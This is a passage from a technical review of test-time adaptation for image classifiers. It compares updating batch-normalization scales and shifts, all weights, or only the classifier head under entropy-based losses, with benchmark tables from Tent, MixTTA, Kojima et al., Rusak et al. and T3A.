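The first version also measured how far the inserted scales and shifts could reduce error when trained on labels. The source model, a narrow 26-layer ResNet, was trained on digits in photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), of which it misclassified 18.2%. Minimizing entropy over the scales and shifts reduced the error to 7.6%, while an oracle that trained them on labels for many epochs reached 0.8%. In the final paper, Wang and colleagues report 10.0% for Tent after one pass over the data and 8.2% after ten.

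The entropy run and the oracle adjusted the same kind of parameters in the same frozen network, so most of the remaining 7.6% error came from the missing labels, not from the restriction to scales and shifts. The result does not mean that scales and shifts could remove nearly all the error on ImageNet-C, because the oracle uses labels, which no test-time method has, and telling ten digits apart is an easy task.

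Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) ran a more extreme experiment in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*. They used labels to train only γ and β in the batch normalization layers of convolutional networks, and froze every other weight at its random initial value. Sufficiently deep ResNets reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring ones for 32% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters elsewhere in the network gave far lower accuracy. Training γ and β switched off about a third of the random features, which is an extreme form of the reweighting that Tent performs.

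These accuracies are far below those of fully trained networks, but Tent starts from useful features and only has to adjust them. The experiment is more relevant as evidence that γ and β are a good choice among equally small sets of parameters, at least for supervised training.

Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, explain how so few parameters can do so much. Consider two random weight matrices with a diagonal matrix between them, V and U, where U maps d inputs to a wider layer of m channels and V maps those back to d outputs. The product is

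VΓU = Σₖ γₖ vₖuₖᵀ

where vₖ is the k-th column of V and uₖᵀ is the k-th row of U. Each term is a fixed random matrix, and the scales determine how much of each goes into the sum. A target matrix of size d × d has d² entries, so with m = d² channels there are as many adjustable scales as equations. Giannou and colleagues prove that the equations have a solution with probability 1. A ReLU between the two matrices is no obstacle, because the inputs are bounded and a large enough shift can keep every channel in the range where the ReLU is linear. The next shift then removes the added constant.

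From this they derive that a random ReLU network can exactly reproduce a target network of width d by adjusting only its normalization parameters, if it has twice the target's depth and d² channels in every other layer. For a target layer with 100 channels and 10,000 weights, the random network needs 10,000 adjustable scales and two million frozen weights. If the target's weight matrices have low rank r, dr channels are enough. With skip connections, the random network can be deeper instead of wider. *Batch normalization is sufficient for universal function approximation in CNNs* (Burkholz, 2024) extends the result to convolutional networks that have at least as many random features as the target has weights.

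Both results show that suitable values of γ and β exist, but not that gradient descent would find them, with or without labels. They also assume a network much larger than its target, whereas Tent adapts a network with one scale per channel to a task that required all of that network's weights. Giannou and colleagues treat the normalization statistics as constants, but Tent recomputes them for every batch. The theory makes the results of Frankle and colleagues less surprising, but it does not guarantee that γ and β can correct any particular corruption in a trained ResNet-50.

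### A gain and a rotation

An example with two channels shows what a diagonal matrix cannot do. Let the channels' clean features be u and v, which are uncorrelated and each have mean 0 and variance 1.

If a corruption turns the values u and v of two channels into 3u and v/2, scales of 1/3 and 2 restore the original values. Normalizing with new batch statistics also restores them, even if the scales stay the same.

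Suppose the corruption rotates the features by 45 degrees. The first channel then contains (u − v)/√2 and the second (u + v)/√2. Both still have mean 0 and variance 1, so recomputing the statistics changes nothing. The scales can make each channel larger or smaller, but the first will always contain u and v in equal amounts. To recover u, the layer would have to add the two channels and divide by √2, which requires nonzero entries off the diagonal.

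Nonzero scales also leave the magnitude of the correlation between two channels unchanged, because γᵢ and γⱼ multiply the covariance of channels i and j by γᵢγⱼ and their standard deviations by |γᵢ| and |γⱼ|. However, the next layer's weights mix the rescaled channels and can produce different correlations in that layer's output.

Changing the scales can correct predictions after a rotation even when it cannot restore the features. If a unit in the next layer adds the two channels, its correct output is u + v, and the scales 0 and √2 restore this exactly. A unit that subtracts the second channel from the first should output u − v, which requires the scales √2 and 0. Either unit can be corrected alone because it has one scale for each weight, but they share the same scales, so both cannot be corrected at once. A two-class classifier's predictions depend on a single difference between logits,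 while a 1,000-class classifier has 999 independent differences that share the same scales. *MixTTA* claims that per-channel updates are geometrically incapable of correcting changes across channels. This is right about the features, but too strong if it is meant to cover the predictions.

### Adding a few cross-channel terms

*MixTTA* presents evidence that real corruptions do change how channels vary together. For each image, it computes the covariance matrix of the features after a normalization layer, once for the clean version and once for the corrupted one, and measures the distance between the two:

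D = (1/N) Σₙ ‖Σₙ(clean) − Σₙ(corrupted)‖

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries and N is the number of images. In a vision transformer on images with Gaussian noise, D grew with the severity of the noise and was much larger in early layers than in late ones. The paper calls D a correlation distance, but covariance matrices also contain the variance of each channel, which scales can correct. A large D alone does not show how much of the change is beyond their reach.

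The proposed remedy adds a small mixing term to the layer:

y = Γx̂ + (AB)ᵀx̂ + β

A has size C × r and B has size r × C, where C is the number of channels and the rank r is 4. For the 768 channels of ViT-B/16, the two matrices together have 6,144 entries, compared with 589,824 for a full matrix. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged before the first update. The experiments add this term to the second normalization layer in each of the first five transformer blocks.

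Two safeguards accompany the mixing term AB. The first adjusts B so that the diagonal of AB is zero, which leaves all per-channel scaling to γ. The second weakens the strongest direction in the gradients of A and B. Each matrix's gradient depends on the other matrix, so a direction that becomes dominant in one is reinforced in both, and the mixing term can shrink to a single direction. In a test on snow with strongly imbalanced classes, only the combination of both safeguards was stable. Accuracy dropped sharply without the second, when one direction came to dominate the features. Without the first, the diagonal of AB kept growing and accuracy also declined.

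With the mixing term, Tent's average accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity rose from 51.2% to 55.2%. Nearly the entire gain came from avoiding failures on snow and frost. On snow, accuracy rose to 57.2% from Tent's original 18.1%, which was barely above the unadapted model's 15.8%. On frost, it rose to 41.6% from 21.2%, which was below the unadapted model's 26.6%. The average gain on the other 13 corruptions was about 0.1 points, and accuracy under shot noise and impulse noise fell by about four points each.

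ReCAP, a later method that updates the same kind of parameters with a more cautious loss, is a better test because it did not fail on any corruption. Mixing raised its average accuracy from 64.0% to 64.9%, with gains on 14 of the 15 corruptions and about 1.5 points on each type of noise. The gain was larger when the corruptions were combined in one stream, from 60.1% to 62.4%. On a ResNet with group normalization, ReCAP improved from 46.8% to 47.9%. DeYO, another method of this kind, lost 0.9 points on that network because its accuracy under fog fell from 56.3% to 20.2%.

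Correcting correlations directly, without learning from entropy, improved accuracy much less. LinearTCA, which aligns the correlations of the final features with one linear transformation, raised the transformer's accuracy only from 31.6% to 32.8%. Adding it to ReCAP raised accuracy from 64.0% to 64.5%, about half the gain from mixing in the early layers. For this transformer, changes across channels seem to add about one percentage point once a stable method has adapted the scales and shifts, while ReCAP gains more than 30 points over no adaptation.

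It is also uncertain whether the mixing term works by restoring the clean correlations. *MixTTA* reports that the term changes the features most in the earliest block, where the noise had also changed them most. But the term is present only in the first five blocks, which makes this pattern more likely. The size of the change also does not show whether the features moved towards the clean features or away from them. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Tent improved predictions while moving the features away from the clean ones.

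The most informative experiment varies the rank. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. EATA, SAR, DeYO and ReCAP all update normalization parameters. To make the update more reliable, they select or weight the test images or modify the update itself.

| Method | No mixing | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
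| Tent | 51.2% | 53.7% | 54.7% | 55.2% | 55.0% | 54.6% | 0.1% |
| EATA | 61.7% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 63.5% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 0.1% |
| SAR | 56.7% | 55.0% | 55.9% | 57.2% | 56.6% | 55.9% | 0.1% |
| DeYO | 63.8% | 64.0% | 65.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 64.9% | 0.1% |
| ReCAP | 64.0% | 63.6% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 64.1% | 63.6% | 0.1% |

Rank 4 is best for all five methods, and it is the only rank at which SAR does better with mixing than without it. The sweep uses the same benchmark as the main results, so the advantage of rank 4 may be somewhat smaller on new data.

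With the full matrix, every method's accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. A full matrix can represent everything a diagonal one can, so the collapse must come from the optimization. *MixTTA* attributes it to the much larger number of free parameters and the loss of the diagonal structure.

The size of the steps may matter just as much. For a single token, a plain gradient step on the full matrix changes each output channel by the product of the learning rate, the incoming gradient and the sum of all squared standardized features, which layer normalization fixes at 768. A step on the diagonal replaces that sum with the channel's own squared feature, which averages 1. At the same learning rate, a step on the full matrix therefore changes the output hundreds of times as much. A much lower rate might have prevented the total collapse, although the decline from rank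 4 to rank 16 suggests that extra freedom makes results worse even when the updates remain stable.

Updating more per-channel scales and shifts can also reduce accuracy. When *MixTTA* extended the updates of DeYO and ReCAP from the normalization layers of nine transformer blocks to all twelve, without any mixing, accuracy fell from 63.8% to 62.1% for DeYO and from 64.0% to 62.4% for ReCAP. The additional 9,216 scales and shifts gave both methods more ways to reduce entropy.

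## Updating all the weights instead

When the loss is entropy alone, updating all the weights tends to give a higher average error than updating only γ and β, because the model collapses on some kinds of data. On data where it does not collapse, updating all the weights often gives a lower error. In vision transformers, updating all the weights also gives a lower average error when the loss guards against collapse. There is less evidence for convolutional networks, and it is mixed.

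### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison between updating all the weights and updating only the scale and shift parameters has to use the same normalization statistics in both runs. Re-estimating the statistics on test data alone accounted for most of Tent's gain on CIFAR-100-C, so a run that keeps the training statistics starts at a large disadvantage, whatever else it updates.

Each set of parameters also needs its own learning rate. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the entropy H by approximately

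ΔH ≈ −η Σᵢ (∂H/∂θᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all the updated parameters θᵢ. Each additional parameter adds a term that is positive or zero, so at the same rate a step on all the weights usually has a much larger effect than a step on γ and β.

Adam, which Wang and colleagues used on the CIFAR datasets, moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small its gradient, so smaller parameters change proportionally more. At the learning rate in the Tent experiments, 0.001, one step changes a scale near 1 by about 0.1%. A weight in a 3×3 convolution over 64 channels has a typical size of √(2/576) ≈ 0.06 at standard initialization, so the same step changes it by nearly 2%. One pass through 10,000 images in batches of 128 takes 79 steps. If all the steps point the same way, the convolution weight moves by more than its own size and the scale by only 8%.

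Both runs should process the images in the same order, and the experimenter should repeat them with several orders. Updates accumulate, so a few misleading batches early on can start a collapse that would not have happened with another order.

The experimenter must also choose the learning rate and the stopping point without labels from the test data. Otherwise, a parameter set that works at one learning rate and collapses at all others would look better than it is, since users of the method would have no labels to find that rate. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) choose all settings on the four ImageNet-C corruptions outside the standard 15 (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation). They then apply those settings unchanged to the other corruptions and datasets.

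Their results depend heavily on the settings. They report the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and can therefore exceed 100%. On the four extra corruptions, a ResNet-50 with new statistics had an mCE of 60.2%. After one epoch of entropy minimization over γ and β, the mCE was 54.3% at a learning rate of 0.0001, 50.0% at 0.001 and 72.5% at 0.01. On the standard corruptions, their tuned version reached 51.6%, compared with 53.5% for Tent as originally reported. Both versions use the same loss and update the same kind of parameters, so tuning alone could explain a two-point gap between methods that update different parameters.

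### The ablation in the Tent paper

Wang and colleagues report that updating all the parameters never improved on the unadapted model. This is the best-known evidence for updating only the scale and shift parameters, but they report it in a single sentence. None of the paper's three versions gives error rates for the experiment in the main text, or mentions tuning the learning rate for the larger set of parameters.

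If the run used new statistics, as Tent does, the result is more drastic than it sounds. On CIFAR-10-C, new statistics alone reduced the error from 40.8% to 17.3%. To end up no better than the unadapted model, the entropy updates must have undone that 23.5-point improvement, which suggests collapse or something close to it. If the run kept the old statistics, the comparison was unfair. In either case, the reported result doesn't show how a well-tuned full update would have performed.

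The final version of the paper also contains a result that seems to contradict the case for updating only the scale and shift parameters. VisDA-C is a benchmark with 12 object classes, with computer renderings as source images and photographs as target images. The unadapted model misclassified 56.1% of the photographs, and Tent reduced this to 45.6% by updating only the scale and shift parameters. When Wang and colleagues updated every layer except the classifier head, the error fell to 39.6%. They took this approach from SHOT, an earlier adaptation method that freezes the head so that the features have to keep fitting the source classes.

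The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the VisDA-C run did not update the full model. But it left out only the head, which in a ResNet-50 with 12 outputs has 24,588 of about 23.5 million parameters, or 0.1%. The number of trainable weights therefore cannot explain why one run failed and the other succeeded.

The remaining possible explanations are the frozen head, the kind of shift and the settings. Moving from renderings to photographs changes shapes and textures as well as image quality, so new features may help the network more than they do when noise is added to familiar photographs. The learning rate may also have suited one run better than the other. The paper does not separate these explanations, but later experiments on transformers indicate roughly how much the frozen head contributes.

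### Four parameter sets on vision transformers

The most complete comparison is by Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2022), in *Robustifying Vision Transformer without Retraining from Scratch by Test-Time Class-Conditional Feature Alignment*. They adapted two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16, to each corruption of ImageNet-C at the highest severity. For each model, they combined four parameter sets with four losses:

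- the scales and shifts of the layer normalization
- the class token, a learned vector that enters the network alongside the image patches and whose final state the classifier reads
- the feature extractor, which is everything except the head
- all the weights

Two of the losses are entropy, as in Tent, and pseudo-labelling, which treats the model's own predictions as correct labels. The third adds a diversity term to the entropy. If pₙ is the prediction for image n in a batch of N and p̄ is the average prediction for the batch, the loss is

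L = (1/N) Σₙ H(pₙ) − H(p̄)

Adding a diversity term to the entropy loss rewards predictions that are individually confident but varied across the batch. If the model assigns all 64 images in a batch to one class with probability 1, the plain entropy loss is zero, its lowest possible value. The plain loss is also zero if the model assigns each image to a different class with the same confidence. With the diversity term, the loss is still 0 in the first case but −log 64, or about −4.2, in the second, so collapsing to one class no longer minimizes it.

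Kojima and colleagues introduced the fourth loss, class-conditional feature alignment. Before deployment, they record the mean and the second and third central moments of the source features, along with the average feature vector of each class. During adaptation, the loss pulls the test features towards these values, using the model's predictions to sort images into classes. The method needs the source data once, to compute the statistics, so it does not meet the strict definition of fully test-time adaptation.

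The table gives the average error over the 15 corruptions. The ± values are standard deviations over three data orders, and entries without one had a deviation of at most 0.1 points. Without adaptation, the error was 61.9% for ViT-B/16 and 53.4% for ViT-L/16.

| Model | Updated parameters | Entropy | Pseudo-labels | Entropy and diversity | Feature alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Layer normalization | 50.6 ± 0.5% | 55.7 ± 1.4% | 45.7% | 43.9% |
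| ViT-B/16 | Class token | 59.4% | 60.6% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Feature extractor | 56.2 ± 2.2% | 60.8 ± 2.1% | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | All weights | 59.1 ± 1.0% | 61.4 ± 2.2% | 44.0% | 41.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | Layer normalization | 42.3% | 44.3% | 42.0% | 40.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | Class token | 50.3% | 51.3% | 50.7% | 49.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | Feature extractor | 43.8 ± 0.6% | 46.5 ± 0.8% | 38.4% | 36.6% |
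| ViT-L/16 | All weights | 44.2 ± 1.1% | 46.9 ± 0.7% | 38.4% | 36.6% |

Updating only the normalization parameters gave the lowest error on both models when the loss was entropy or pseudo-labels. With either of the other two losses, updating the feature extractor or the full model gave lower error, by about two points on ViT-B/16 and 3.6 on ViT-L/16. Kojima and colleagues conclude that pure entropy minimization requires limiting which parameters are updated, but that a suitable loss does not.

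Even with entropy as the only loss, updating all the weights reduced the average error of both transformers, whereas Wang and colleagues found no improvement. A small parameter set is not enough by itself. The class token in ViT-B/16 has only 768 numbers, and the results of updating it barely varied with the data order, but doing so never lowered the model's error by more than four points.

### Where the full update fails

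The averages combine two very different outcomes. On ViT-B/16 with the entropy loss, updating all the weights beat updating the normalization parameters on eight of the 15 corruptions: three types of blur (defocus, glass and motion), brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. On the other seven, it left the model worse than it was before adaptation. Averaging the published errors within each group gives the following:

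| Corruptions | Unadapted | Entropy, normalization | Entropy, all weights | With diversity, normalization | With diversity, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight on which the full update did better | 56.9% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 41.3% | 39.5% |
| Seven on which it did harm | 67.7% | 60.4% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 49.1% |

The full update did almost two points better than the restricted one in the first group but 20 points worse in the second. The diversity term made little difference in the first group but lowered the error of the full update by more than 31 points in the second. With that term, updating all the weights beat updating only the normalization parameters on all 15 corruptions.

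The pattern is even clearer in the larger transformer. With entropy alone, the full update did better than the scale-and-shift update on 12 corruptions, with an average error of 38.6% compared with 41.8%. It did worse on the other three, by enough to lose its overall lead: snow (70.9% compared with 45.3%), frost (79.6% compared with 46.3%) and fog (49.4% compared with 41.4%).

The fog result had a standard deviation of 20.6 points. Two runs with errors of about 37% and one with an error of about 73% would produce this mean and deviation, so probably only one of the three data orders led to collapse. A single run could therefore have shown either collapse or no collapse, depending on the data order.

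A high initial error does not reliably predict these failures. Contrast was the hardest corruption for the unadapted ViT-B/16, with an error of 88.9%, but the full update reduced it to 54.9%. On frost, the full update raised the error from 57.6% to 71.9%. Even someone with labels to measure the source model's accuracy could not have used it to tell which corruptions were safe for a full update.

With the entropy loss, updating only the feature extractor and freezing the head gave a lower average error than updating the full model, by 2.9 points on ViT-B/16 and 0.4 on ViT-L/16. About four fifths of the gain on the smaller model came from fog, where the result again varied greatly with the data order. With the diversity term or feature alignment, freezing the head made almost no difference. If convolutional networks behave similarly, the frozen head alone is unlikely to explain why the larger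 update worked on VisDA-C.

Kojima and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for every parameter set, so the comparison does not meet the standard of separate tuning. However, they clipped gradients to a maximum total length of 1, so no step could be longer than 0.001 before momentum, regardless of how many parameters it involved. Even for the restricted update, clipping reduced Tent's error with ViT-B/16 on Gaussian noise from 97.3% to 66.3%.

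Tuning the learning rate separately for each kind of update could move the results in either direction. A lower rate might prevent some of the full update's failures with plain entropy, while a higher rate might improve the normalization-only results with the safer losses and narrow the full update's lead.

### A tuned comparison on a convolutional network

Rusak and colleagues did search over settings. They adapted a ResNet-50 with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.05 and different numbers of epochs, and compared three parameter sets on the four extra corruptions. Their loss for this experiment was robust pseudo-labelling, not entropy:

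ℓ = (1 − p^q) / q

p is the probability of the predicted class, and q was 0.8 in the final settings. The gradient at the logits is the ordinary pseudo-label gradient multiplied by p^q. This factor is 0.92 for a prediction with 90% confidence and 0.16 for one with 10% confidence, so doubtful labels have much less influence.

| Updated parameters | mCE |
|---|---|
| None, old statistics | 69.5% |
| None, new statistics | 60.2% |
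| Last layer | 60.2% |
| All weights | 51.5% |
| γ and β | 48.9% |

Updating all the weights improved on the new statistics by 8.7 points, and updating γ and β improved on them by 11.3. The 2.6-point gap is not random variation, since the standard deviation across seeds for the restricted update was only 0.02. Rusak and colleagues contrast their result with the Tent paper's because, although they too found the restricted update better, the full update still helped considerably. They also say that full adaptation is possible on smaller networks such as ResNet-18, but give no figures alongside the comparison. Their paper lists 5,300 affine parameters for ResNet-50, which appears to be a slip for 53,000.

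Most learning rates in the search were ten times apart, and the paper does not report which rate was best for the full update. If the ideal rate lay between two of these or below the lowest, the full update can do better than the reported 51.5%. Still, this result is better evidence for the restriction in convolutional networks than the sentence in the Tent paper, because it includes numbers and a learning-rate search.

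In the same paper, Rusak and colleagues got the opposite result with a vision transformer, ViT-S/16, which is similar in size to a ResNet-50. Its mCE on the standard corruptions fell from 62.3% to 51.8% when they updated the affine layers, to 45.2% with the linear layers and to 43.5% with all the weights. They therefore recommend adapting γ and β in convolutional networks and all the weights in vision transformers.

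But this experiment changed the loss along with the architecture. It used DINO, a self-supervised method in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's soft predictions. The model had also been pretrained with DINO. Kojima and colleagues found that their transformers did better with the restricted update when the loss was entropy. Using a transformer therefore doesn't by itself make full adaptation the better choice, and the recommendation should also specify the loss.

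### How MEMO and CoTTA protect a full update

MEMO, a method that Zhang, Levine and Finn introduced in 2021, updates all the weights for one test image at a time. It makes B altered copies of the image, for example by cropping or changing colours, and averages the model's predictions for them. The loss is the entropy of this average prediction p̄, which separates into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/B) Σ_b H(p_b) + (1/B) Σ_b KL(p_b ‖ p̄)

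where p_b is the prediction for copy b and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The first part is the ordinary entropy, and the second measures disagreement among the copies. If the model is certain that one copy shows a cat and equally certain that another shows a dog, the ordinary entropy is zero but the MEMO loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The model can reduce this loss only by making its predictions agree.

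After one gradient step, MEMO classifies the original image and restores the source weights. This reset is its main protection, because it prevents an error on one image from affecting the next. Because of the reset, MEMO's results don't show that a long sequence of unsupervised updates to all the weights is safe. The reset also prevents MEMO from learning from earlier images, and Rusak and colleagues note that methods such as Tent, which use many images, outperform it. Their text correctly describes MEMO as updating all the weights, although their summary table lists it among the methods that update affine parameters. They suggest testing whether MEMO would work better if it updated only γ and β.

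CoTTA, from 2022, does accumulate updates to all the weights, and it has two main safeguards. The first is a teacher, a second copy of the network whose weights are a slowly moving average of the adapted model's weights. The teacher provides soft labels, and when the source model is unsure about the images, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies. The loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's prediction q and the adapted model's prediction p, and its gradient at the logit zₖ is

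∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − qₖ

CoTTA's gradient is zero when the model's prediction matches its teacher's, whereas entropy minimization keeps pushing an uncertain prediction towards greater confidence. CoTTA therefore does not directly train the model to be more confident than its teacher, although both can still drift together.

The other safeguard, stochastic restoration, limits that drift. After each update, CoTTA resets a small random selection of weights to their source values. If the chance of a reset is 1% per step, a weight has a 37% chance of going 100 steps without one and almost no chance of going 1,000. Most weights therefore retain only recent updates. CoTTA has to keep three complete sets of weights in memory, for the adapted model, the teacher and the source model.

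In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, CoTTA's error on ImageNet-C was 0.8 points lower than Tent's. This difference does not isolate the benefit of updating more weights, because CoTTA also changes the loss and the labels. The result does show that a full update can work on a convolutional network if the method controls how errors accumulate.

### Whether the restriction makes up for a weak loss

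These experiments suggest that updating only γ and β compensates for a weakness of the entropy loss, which permits collapse. Kojima and colleagues' results strongly support this for transformers. They kept the model, data, optimizer and learning rate the same and changed the loss, and the ranking reversed on both networks. The results on individual corruptions also fit this explanation, since the diversity term helped the full update most where plain entropy had failed.

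The inference is less secure for convolutional networks. On VisDA-C, plain entropy minimization worked better when it updated almost all the weights than when it updated only γ and β, so a weak loss does not always require restricting the update. In the ResNet-50 experiment of Rusak and colleagues, updating only γ and β still worked better, even though the full update did not collapse. That experiment used robust pseudo-labelling, which reduces the influence of doubtful labels but has no diversity term, so it does not show whether a loss like that of Kojima and colleagues would reverse the ranking. A direct test would update each parameter set in a batch-normalized ResNet-50, with and without a diversity term, and tune the learning rate for each of the four combinations.

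More recent results suggest that the difference can be small. On a ResNet-50, the errors of the two versions of SURGEON (2025) differed by only 0.3 points. In contrast, the full mixing matrix in *MixTTA* led to collapse even with losses more conservative than Tent's, though perhaps because the steps were too large.

Much current work keeps the restriction without comparing it with a full update. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) follows Tent in updating only affine parameters, but also freezes those in the top layers, which it considers more sensitive and more important to the original model. *AcTTA* includes an ablation comparing normalization parameters with adjustable activation functions, and finds that the best choice depends on the network. Niu and colleagues describe partial updates as a trade-off between capacity and stability, which fits the transformer results well. Maharana and colleagues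 object to the computing resources that full updates require, partly because the gradient has to reach the shallow layers, but this is almost equally true of Tent.

A loss that makes updating all the weights safe on a benchmark may not make it safe in deployment. The diversity term assumes that each batch contains many classes, as in the shuffled test sets that Kojima and colleagues used. A wildlife camera may instead record 64 consecutive images of the same deer. If the model correctly and confidently assigns them all to one class, the loss is zero, but the model could lower it to −4.2 by confidently assigning each image to a different class. The diversity term therefore pushes the model away from the correct answer, and updating all the weights gives the model more ways to change its predictions in that direction.

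## Updating the classifier head instead

The classifier head takes the least compute to adapt of any part of a network, but minimizing entropy over the head alone tends to do worse than Tent, and in several experiments it did worse than no adaptation. Changing the head works better when the update comes from averaged features or a few true labels instead of the entropy gradient.

### Lower entropy without new predictions

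Wang and colleagues found that updating only the last layer could improve results at first, but further optimization made them worse. They report this in one sentence, without giving error rates or explaining why it happens. The entropy gradient suggests a likely reason.

An image with logits 2, 1 and 0 has a prediction entropy of about 0.83. Doubling every weight and bias in the head changes the logits to 4, 2 and 0 and lowers the entropy to about 0.44, but the top class stays the same. If the second class is correct, the cross-entropy loss rises from 1.41 to 2.14 because the model has become more confident in a wrong answer.

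This shortcut is open for nearly every image. If a factor s multiplies all the logits z, the entropy H changes at the rate

dH/ds = −s · Var_p(z), where Var_p(z) = Σₖ pₖzₖ² − (Σₖ pₖzₖ)²

The variance is positive unless all the logits are equal, so a larger s always lowers the entropy. Let θ stand for all the weights and biases of the head. A plain gradient step with learning rate η changes their squared length to

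‖θ_new‖² = ‖θ‖² + 2η · mean[Var_p(z)] + η²‖∇H‖²

where the mean is over the batch and ∇H is the gradient of the batch's average entropy. Neither added term can be negative, so without weight decay the head grows at every step.

Growth alone cannot reduce accuracy, because it leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. The decline must come from the rest of the update, which moves each class's weight vector towards the features of images that the model already assigns to that class. This can help early on by adapting the vectors to the altered features. But misclassified images move the wrong class's vector towards their features, and a class that the model predicts too often also gains a larger bias, which raises its score for every image. The growing logits also give wrong predictions high confidence. These effects would explain an early gain followed by a decline, but Wang and colleagues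 published no error curves that could test this explanation.

### The same shortcut in the last normalization layer

Scales and shifts can enlarge the logits too. If a normalization layer comes directly before the head, the logits are

z = W(γx̂ + β) + b

and doubling γ and β doubles everything except the head's bias b. ViT-B/16 has such a layer, so Tent can take the shortcut there with 1,536 parameters. If b is zero, the formula for the growth of θ also holds for this layer's γ and β.

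ResNet-50 adds the output of its last normalization layer to the skip connection, so doubling that output alone does not double the features. Tent would have to double γ and β in four normalization layers of the last stage: the final one in each of the three blocks and the one on the shortcut. The ReLUs and the average pooling preserve the factor of two, and the other normalization layers in the stage cancel it when they use batch statistics. Tent updates all 16,384 affine parameters in the four layers.

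The shortcut is therefore a weak reason to prefer γ and β to the head. The two still differ in degree, because the head has a separate weight vector and bias for each class, while all classes share the same scales and shifts. But a shift β in the last normalization layer adds Wβ to the logits of every image, so it can also favour particular classes.

Freezing the final normalization layer of a transformer, as the *MixTTA* baselines do, prevents this. Layer normalization fixes the length of x̂, so the earlier layers can only change its direction.

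### What a new head can recover

The stronger argument for updating γ and β is that doing so changes features before they reach the head. If a corruption gives images of two classes the same final features, no head can separate them. Tent can adjust features much earlier, for example by weakening a noisy channel before later layers mix it with others.

However, if the final features still contain the information, the head can correct more than scales can. Suppose the corruption multiplies the features by an invertible matrix A. Changing the head's weights from W to WA⁻¹ then restores every logit, even if A is a rotation, which per-channel scales cannot undo.

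How much information survives in the features depends on the shift. Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, measured this on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 on three and tested it on the fourth, where it averaged 72.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning only the head on labelled images from the fourth collection raised accuracy to 82.9%, and fine-tuning the whole network raised it to 84.7%. Fine-tuning the head alone therefore produced 10.4 points of the full 12.2-point gain.

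That result may not carry over to image corruptions. When Rusak and colleagues updated only the last layer of a ResNet-50, they found no gain over using new normalization statistics, although poor pseudo-labels may be part of the reason.

### Why SHOT freezes the head

SHOT (source hypothesis transfer) freezes the head and adapts everything before it. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, reason that the head still holds information about the source data once the data are gone. Ordinary training moves the features of each class close to that class's weight vector, so fixed vectors can serve as targets for the new features. If the vectors could move, the model could lower its entropy by moving them to the new features instead.

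Liang and colleagues also train the source model with class vectors of equal length, so that no class scores higher just because its vector is longer. Equal lengths do not remove the scaling shortcut, because a batch-normalization layer sits directly before the head and its γ and β can still grow.

Entropy minimization can reduce accuracy even when the classifier head is frozen. On Office-Home, a dataset of 65 kinds of everyday objects in four visual styles, minimizing entropy alone reduced accuracy from 60.2% to 55.5%. Adding the diversity term raised it to 70.5%.

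SHOT reached 71.8% by adding pseudo-labels that do not come directly from the head. It averages the new features for each class, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and relabels every image with the class of the nearest average. For example, an image of the second class might get probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Entropy minimization would push this prediction towards the first class, but the pseudo-label can correct it.

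The paper's ablations vary the losses and the architecture but do not include a trainable head. Kojima and colleagues compared trainable and frozen heads on vision transformers and found that freezing the head made almost no difference once the loss included the diversity term.

### Class prototypes instead of gradients

T3A, the method that Iwasawa and Matsuo propose, replaces the head's class vectors with averages of test features and leaves the rest of the network unchanged:

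1. Start a set for each class with the head's own vector for that class, scaled to length 1.
2. Classify each new image with the original head and add its feature vector, also scaled to length 1, to the set of the predicted class.
3. In each set, keep only the vectors with the lowest prediction entropy, up to a chosen number.
4. Average each set into a prototype and assign the image to the class whose prototype has the largest dot product with its features.

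With two features, for example, a class vector (1, 0) and one stored image (0.6, 0.8) give the prototype (0.8, 0.4), whose length is 0.89. An average of unit vectors cannot be longer than 1, so T3A cannot use the scaling shortcut. Step 2 always uses the original head, so a mistake in the prototypes cannot produce more wrong labels. T3A can still store misclassified images, but it lacks the feedback loop of entropy minimization. It also needs almost no extra computation, and each image influences its own prediction, whereas Tent's gradient step only affects the next batch.

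Iwasawa and Matsuo compared T3A with several alternatives on VLCS and three other benchmarks. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home is the dataset from the SHOT experiments, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, trained each time on all the domains except the test domain.

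| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 74.3% | 84.1% | 66.9% | 45.8% | 67.8% |
| New statistics only | 71.3% | 85.8% | 66.4% | 42.3% | 66.5% |
| Tent | 75.4% | 87.0% | 66.9% | 42.6% | 68.0% |
| Entropy over the head | 72.4% | 84.4% | 66.2% | 42.4% | 66.4% |
| Entropy over one added normalization layer | 65.6% | 84.9% | 67.7% | 42.7% | 65.2% |
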